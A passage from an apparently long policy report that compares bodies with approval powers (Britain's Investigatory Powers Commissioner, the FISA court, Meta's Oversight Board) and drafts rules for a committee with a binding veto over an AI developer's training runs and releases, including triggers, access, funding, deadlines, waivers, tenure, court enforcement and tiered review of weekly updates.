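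Britain's commissioners also refused few applications in 2023, as in earlier years, and public authorities made just under 360,000 authorisations, according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* (2025). Dividing the refusals by that total would not give a meaningful rate, because the total includes many routine requests, such as those for phone records, that no commissioner approves individually.

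In its report on 2019, IPCO said that commissioners had refused a number of police applications to hack equipment under "thematic" warrants, which cover a group of people or devices instead of a single one, and had asked for more information about others. IPCO also reported for 2018 that commissioners had encouraged the agencies to brief them well before submitting anything new or contentious. Like the American drafts, these briefings let the agencies deal with objections early, which keeps the number of formal refusals down.

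Britain differs more from the United States in what happens after approval. IPCO approves warrants and also inspects the organisations that use them, which include more than 600 public authorities according to Starmer (2025). It carried out 380 inspections in 2022, according to its *Report published on oversight and use of investigatory powers*. In the example above, inspectors who compared one in ten approved warrants with the agents' files could find about four of the 40 hidden omissions. They would find these only after the surveillance had begun, but agents who expect such checks have a reason to be more candid. The commissioners can also learn from the inspectors which applicants to distrust.

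However, an office that inspects the use of warrants it has approved may be reluctant to publicise its own mistakes. In IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024*, Sir Brian Leveson, who heads the office, described a "generally strong culture of compliance". That may well be true, but he is partly assessing a system he helps to run. The American inspector general had no approvals to defend. Still, the findings on Page were published more than two years after the surveillance ended, and few targets attract as much attention as he did.

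IPCO also has a standing Technology Advisory Panel, whereas the FISA court appoints technical advisers for particular cases. A standing panel is more likely to notice when new software changes the effect of a power that judges have already approved, as the American search filters did. Such changes may become more common. In November 2026 more than two dozen advocacy groups warned that AI is making it cheaper and easier for the government to compile and analyse Americans' data, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*. An agency that already has a warrant may see no need to apply for a new one when it gains such tools.

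## Which powers, information rights and procedures make a refusal binding

Seven of the twelve arrangements in this table can delay an action, at least on paper. The known failures among those seven usually happened because nobody submitted the decision or the applicant left out important facts.

| | Coverage | Information | Without approval | Time and staff | Ways round it | Who chooses or pays |
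|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial IRBs | Trials with federal money or FDA-regulated products | Applicant's papers | Waits | One firm voted within 48 hours | Try another board | Applicant picks and pays the firm |
| Axon's ethics board | What Axon brought to it | What Axon shared | Goes ahead | Part-time members | Announce without asking | Axon |
| Deployment Safety Board | Models above capability thresholds | Tests of the model | Meant to wait | Undisclosed | Deploy first, or claim a clearance | OpenAI and Microsoft |
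| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Releases; internal tests unclear | What company directors receive | Waits if the committee objects | Part-time members, no known staff | Work that is not a release | The nonprofit's board |
| Anthropic's Trust | No known approval right | Notices and reports | Goes ahead | Part-time trustees | Founders and shareholders can dissolve it | Trustees elect successors |
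| China's filing system | Public services, not internal use | Company tests and officials' own questions | Waits | Undisclosed; about 64 clearances a month | Launch abroad first | The state |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Verifiers see unredacted records | Goes ahead | Deadlines counted in days | Order lapses if officials are late | Developers pay verifiers |
| Pentagon senior review | Autonomous weapons without an exemption | The service's papers and tests | Waits | Three officials with other jobs | Waiver, or a "semi-autonomous" label | The department |
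| Article 36 reviews | New weapons; software varies | State and supplier data | Varies by country | Three lawyers in Britain in 2016 | Treat software as mere advice | Mostly defence ministries |
| Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon | Two kinds of use | Almost nothing after delivery | Forbidden, but nothing blocks it | None | Change supplier | Anthropic |
| FISA court | Individual wiretaps; general rules for foreign targets | The government's account | Waits | Legal staff, seven days' notice | Leave out facts | The Chief Justice |
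| Judicial Commissioners | The most intrusive warrants | Papers, then inspections | Normally waits | Inspectors and a technology panel | Leave out facts | Senior judges only |

An approval right therefore needs supporting rules. The draft rules below are for a committee that reviews an AI developer, but with small changes most would also suit a defence ministry. Meta already has several of them in writing, and its Oversight Board has had six years to test them.

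### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta announced the Oversight Board in 2018, after years of criticism over privacy and hate speech, and the Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Its 21 members decide whether particular posts stay up. Under the Board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023), Meta must carry out each ruling promptly unless doing so could break the law. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days but may decline.

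A case from Cambodia shows the difference between an order and a recommendation from the Oversight Board. In January 2023 the prime minister, Hun Sen, said in a speech streamed on Facebook that critics of his party could face legal action or a beating. Meta decided that the video broke its rules but left it up as newsworthy, and referred the case to the Board. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. Meta's *Video of a Speech from the Cambodian Prime Minister* (2023) records that the company removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

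The same limit now applies to AI-generated videos. In September 2026 the Board overruled Meta and found that a fake video of a British local politician should come down (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*). That month it also called Meta's rules on such videos inadequate (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). It could order Meta to deal with the video but not to change the rules.

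Recommendations have still had some effect. Meta had answered 326 of them by the end of 2025, according to its own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of the Board, say in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of them in whole or in part, though a recommendation adopted "in part" may have changed very little. Douek (2024), an outside scholar, also credits the Board with meaningful independence and real reforms, despite the paper's sceptical title, *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*.

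Meta can ignore the Oversight Board when setting policy. It loosened its content rules in January 2025 "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", according to the Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*. Power over single cases would matter more at an AI company, where one case might concern a model with hundreds of millions of users. A committee there would still want a say over changes to the safety framework, as Anthropic's revision of its own policy illustrated.

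A majority of the Board must approve any amendment to its charter, as must Meta and a majority of the trustees who manage the Board's money. Unlike the Pentagon, which can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons, Meta therefore cannot change the Board's powers alone.

### Events that trigger a review

> The company must submit a proposal before it starts a training run above a set size, runs a new frontier model on its own systems, releases a model, opens an existing model to a new kind of use, makes a material change, or restarts any of these after a security failure.

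An outsider could check most of these events against computer logs and contracts, so the company cannot avoid review by deciding that a project is harmless. "Material" needs a definition that engineers can apply without much judgement. For example, a change could count as material if it gives the model new tools or raises its score on an agreed test of dangerous abilities by a set amount.

The list includes opening a model to a new use because reviews at a single point tend to miss what happens afterwards. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), which treats the veto as a basic tool of AI governance, points out that IRBs protect the people in a study but have no authority over harm to anyone else or over later uses of the findings. A committee that reviewed only releases could approve a chatbot and have no say when the company later sold it to an army.

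The rule would produce many more submissions than a review of releases alone. Companies would also have reason to split one training run into several that each fall below the size limit, or to call a release a "preview". Counting related runs together would address the splitting. Both tactics are harder to hide if someone outside the company can start a review. Meta's own referrals to its Oversight Board have slowed, but the Board still has cases to hear because users can appeal to it, as Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in 2026.

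Employees are better placed than users to notice a dangerous test. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a government-backed project to build very advanced AI, would let any worried employee trigger a short halt, while longer halts would need more senior approval. Before training resumed, the engineers would have to convince a board that the risks were tolerable. A similar rule would have covered OpenAI's restart of its cyber tests in July 2026.

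### Approval in writing

No covered action may begin until the company has a written approval that names the model version, the permitted use and any conditions. Silence counts as refusal. The company needs no approval to shut a model down or restrict its use.

Nobody could then skip a review just because someone said the lawyers had cleared it, which is what Murati said Altman told her. Having the company's release software block any model without a valid approval number would be safer still. Naming the version in the approval also stops managers from using an old approval for a new model.

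Without the exception for shutdowns, a rule this strict could keep a dangerous model running until the committee met. A repair that changes the model's behaviour would still need approval, so the committee must be able to approve such repairs quickly.

For most developers this would be a large change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the published frameworks of 12 companies and found that only three had oversight by a board-level risk committee. In most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead.

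The voting rule also affects how strict a committee is. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends simple majorities for decisions that the project can reverse and larger majorities for those it cannot. Suppose each of five members has a 30% chance of voting for an unsafe model and a 90% chance of voting for a safe one, and they judge independently. If approval requires three votes, the committee approves about 16% of unsafe models and 99% of safe ones. If it requires four, the committee approves about 3% and 92%. Real members read the same papers and share some mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but requiring more votes is still an easy way to be careful about irreversible decisions such as publishing a model's weights.

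### Access to the system and its makers

Reviewers may use the model themselves, read raw test results and logs, and question any employee without a manager present. They design or choose some of the tests. The company must tell them, without being asked, about evidence against its proposal.

Meta's Oversight Board has a weaker right to information, limited to what is "reasonably required" for its decisions. In 2021 the Board reported that it had asked the company, then called Facebook, 156 questions. Facebook answered 130, partly answered 12 and declined to answer 14, sometimes because it considered the question irrelevant.

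The Board's worst information gap concerned cross-check, a Facebook programme it did not know to ask about, which gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal. Facebook did not mention the programme when it asked the Board to review Donald Trump's suspension, and disclosed it only when the Board asked whether ordinary moderation applied to Trump's page. Facebook then said that cross-check covered a "small number of decisions", a phrase it later admitted could mislead. After a whistleblower's disclosures reached the Wall Street Journal, Facebook agreed to share documents with the Board and to volunteer relevant context in future. The Board eventually made 32 recommendations on cross-check, and Meta reported much shorter delays in reviewing the posts.

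Reviewers also need to know who prepared the evidence. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, found that OpenAI's leadership appointed the members of its internal Safety Advisory Group. The directors relied on that group's reports to check the same leadership. Caputo proposed that the directors ratify the appointments. Letting reviewers talk directly to the engineers would help even if the appointment process didn't change.

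Giving more people access to an unreleased model makes theft and leaks more likely, since each person is another target for spies. Reviewers could work on the company's premises and computers, which reduces the risk but lets managers see what the reviewers examine. A company can also obstruct a review by coaching its staff or handing over more documents than reviewers can read. Unless reviewers compare the two, it can supply a different version of the model from the one it plans to release.

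### Staff and money

The body hires and dismisses its own staff. The company pays three years of the body's funding in advance into a trust from which it cannot withdraw. A formula tied to the company's spending on computing sets the amount.

Suppose a committee has four part-time members who each work 10 hours a month, and it receives 18 items a month. Each member has 33 minutes per item, which is enough to read a summary and ask a question or two. Adding five full-time staff who each work 150 hours a month would raise the total time per item from about 2 hours to about 44.

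| | Hours a month | Hours per item |
|---|---|---|
| Four members | 40 | 2.2 |
| Five staff | 750 | 41.7 |
| Together | 790 | 43.9 |

The members would still have only 33 minutes each, so they would rely heavily on what the staff told them. Much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority would pass to the staff, which is why the committee should hire them rather than borrow them from the company. The five would cost $3 million a year, at $600,000 each.

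Meta's Oversight Board had far more funding than that. In 2024 Meta promised it at least $30 million a year for three years, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. The money goes into an irrevocable trust, and the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* says Meta cannot take it back if it dislikes a decision.

But Meta can decide not to pay more. In May 2026 it added $13 million to fund the Oversight Board through 2028. Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* presented this as a renewed commitment. Platformer's sources described a sharp cut in 2026, signs of further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and a possible end to funding after that. Staff were expecting layoffs. The cuts may not be punishment for the Board's harsh criticism of Meta in 2025, since Meta was also cutting costs to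 pay for AI data centres, but they weaken the Board either way.

A formula would prevent this kind of gradual squeeze. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, by a founding member of the Board, suggests a fund that the whole industry pays into. The Board could also look for other clients, and its members have argued that their experience would help AI companies. But taking on other clients would mean changing the Board's legal documents, as Quartz (2026) noted, and Meta must agree to any change to the charter.

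A body with secure funding may do too little. Platformer's *The unbearable slowness of Meta's Oversight Board* called the Board "shockingly lazy" for hearing three cases in a quarter when users had submitted 347,000. Three is very few, even for a body that sets precedents and can reasonably hear only a tiny share of appeals. Publishing how many items the staff reviewed, and how long each took, would make idleness easier to spot.

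Governments that want to license AI models would need to hire and train reviewers before the rules took effect. *Certified Safe* (2024), a blueprint for such a licensing system, says the system would need significant preparatory work before it could be effective.

### A deadline that does not favour either side

> The body decides within 20 working days of receiving a complete file. This period pauses while the company owes the body information. If the body misses the deadline, the company still may not take the action, but it may ask a judge to order a decision within five days.

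The Hun Sen case took 234 days from the speech to Meta's final answer. The video had 600,000 views before the Oversight Board accepted the case, and attackers beat several opposition members in the months after the speech. The delay did so much harm because the video stayed up in the meantime. If an action has to wait for approval, delay mainly hurts the company and the people who would have benefited from the product.

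A company facing a deadline may hand over thousands of pages on the last day it can. Pausing the review period until the file is complete removes the incentive to withhold information, but a hostile or overworked reviewer could then call every file incomplete. The body should therefore have to list what is missing within five days, and should be allowed to add to the list only when an answer raises something new.

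### Reasons for every decision

The body explains each approval and refusal in writing. It names the strongest evidence against its decision and the facts that would lead it to decide differently. It publishes the explanation within 30 days, without details that would help an attacker.

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that a body that can dominate another through a veto or dismissal has no formal incentive to explain itself. Their example is OpenAI's board, whose 2023 decision looked arbitrary to outsiders. Giving reasons also helps later applicants. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, publishes its decisions and treats earlier ones as highly persuasive in similar cases.

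Having to re-examine a decision can be enough to make a company reverse it. When the Oversight Board was shortlisting its first cases, it asked Facebook to confirm that they were eligible for review. By June 2021 Facebook had found that its decisions in 38 of them were wrong, and it corrected 35 without a ruling. In the other three, the users had already deleted their posts.

Writing reasons takes time, and a busy committee will be tempted to reuse the same paragraph. Having to name the evidence against its decision makes this harder, because that evidence differs from one model to the next. The duty to give reasons has to cover approvals too, or refusing will take more work than approving, as it does under Hegseth's memorandum on counter-drone weapons.

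### Waivers and overrides

> Only the chief executive may waive a review or override a refusal, and must do so in a signed statement that the body receives before the action begins. The waiver or override lapses after 30 days unless the body agrees to extend it. A public authority gets a copy of the statement within three days. Nobody may use either power to publish a model's weights.

An emergency can justify overriding a safety committee, for example when hospitals under cyberattack need a defensive tool that the committee has not finished reviewing. If there is no lawful way to do this, somebody will probably do it unlawfully and hide it.

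Cohen and Suzor describe a similar rule for drug companies, under which a production manager needs the chief executive's signature to overrule an unfavorable report from quality control. The signature keeps the chief executive from later claiming not to have known, though it does not prevent a bad decision. A copy held by an attorney general keeps the company as a whole from making the same claim.

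The obvious abuse is to claim one emergency after another, each time using a new 30-day waiver for a slightly different model. Counting all versions of a model together would prevent most of this. Congress may hear of a Pentagon waiver a month late, but the oversight body should hear of an AI waiver beforehand, because software can spread within hours.

### Terms and dismissal

> Members serve one six-year term, and their terms end in different years. Only a court may remove them, and only for misconduct or incapacity. They may not work for the company or invest in it during their term or for two years afterwards. If a seat is empty for 60 days, the remaining members fill it.

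Caputo takes the idea of protected terms from independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms so that no president can quickly replace them all. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve up to three terms of three years, and the trustees may not dismiss them over a decision about content. But Meta appoints the trustees, who also oversee renewals, so a member who wants another term might avoid annoying Meta, although there is no evidence that this has happened. A single long term would remove that incentive.

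With six-year terms, a member who understood the models of 2026 may be out of date by 2030. A company would also have to keep members who were merely mediocre. Full-time staff can partly make up for this, because the body can replace them at any time.

Protecting individual members does not help if the company can abolish the committee. Cohen and Suzor note that Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after a change of owner and that Google dismantled its AI ethics board. The company's charter should therefore bar the company from abolishing the committee without the committee's consent. The company could also disable the committee less visibly by leaving seats empty, which the rule on vacancies addresses.

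Caputo concedes that this independence slows a company down. American courts have grown hostile to independent agencies on similar grounds, because the agencies limit the president's control of the executive branch. That constitutional objection does not apply to a committee inside a private company, but a chief executive will object to the delay.

### Someone who can go to court

The approval right is in the company's charter or in a statute. The committee and a named public official may each ask a court to stop an unapproved action. The court decides only whether the action needed approval and had it.

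When a company breaks a contract, courts often award money rather than ordering it to keep its promise, and money does little good once a dangerous model has been released. A right in the charter or in a statute is easier to enforce by court order. The last sentence of the rule keeps the case short, because a judge could check in an afternoon whether the company had a valid approval, but would need weeks of expert testimony to decide whether a model was safe.

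Meta's Oversight Board says it has never needed such a rule, because Meta has followed every ruling on content. But deleting a post costs Meta almost nothing, so this record is weak evidence that a company would obey expensive orders. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes that Congress give a government project's board the power to permit or forbid actions, so that defying the board would break the law.

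A public official with a grudge could use this right to harass a company, although it is hard to do much damage when the only question is whether a document exists. Companies may also release a model first and dispute the refusal afterward. To deter this, the penalty has to exceed what they would gain, and a $1 million fine like New York's would be too small for a large developer.

### Keeping up with weekly releases

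The most common practical objection to such committees is that AI companies change their products every week. If every update had to wait 20 working days, a company that updated weekly would always have about four waiting, and some would be repairs. A committee that tried to review every update the same way would either stop the company from working or start approving updates without reading them.

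An AI committee could divide its 18 monthly items by risk and treat them differently. Meta's Oversight Board, according to its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, makes three kinds of binding decision: standard reviews, short summary decisions for cases in which Meta has already reversed its original decision, and rapid decisions for emergencies.

| | Full review | Short review | Standing conditions |
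|---|---|---|---|
| Example | New frontier model, or a restart after a break-in | New tools for an existing model | Small update that passes agreed tests |
| Items a month | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Hours per item for each member | 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Staff hours per item | 200 | 40 | 5 |
| When the body looks | Before | Before | Mostly after |

This uses up each member's 10 hours and 690 of the staff's 750 hours. The members now have three hours for each of the two most important decisions, instead of 33 minutes.

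Standing conditions are limits that the committee approves in advance, like those suggested for the drone boat's software. They might allow any update that adds no new tools, serves the same customers and stays below set scores on tests of dangerous abilities. The company could release such an update at once and send the committee the test results the same day. As with modified weapons, each update should be compared with the last version that had a full review.

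Managers will be tempted to put risky updates in the fastest category. With their remaining 60 hours, the staff could thoroughly check two of the ten small updates each month, chosen at random. A company that mislabelled one update a month would have a 20% chance of being caught each time and a 93% chance of being caught at least once in a year (1 − 0.8¹²). If the penalty were losing the fast category for six months, a company that depends on weekly updates would have good reason to label them honestly.

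Checks after the fact cannot undo harm, so anything irreversible should get a full review beforehand, however small it looks. A full review would take up to a month, and a competitor without a committee could use that time to get ahead. The developer can recover some of that time by letting reviewers start during training. If submissions doubled, the committee should let the queue grow rather than spend half as long on each one. The developer could shorten the queue by paying for more reviewers or submitting fewer proposals.
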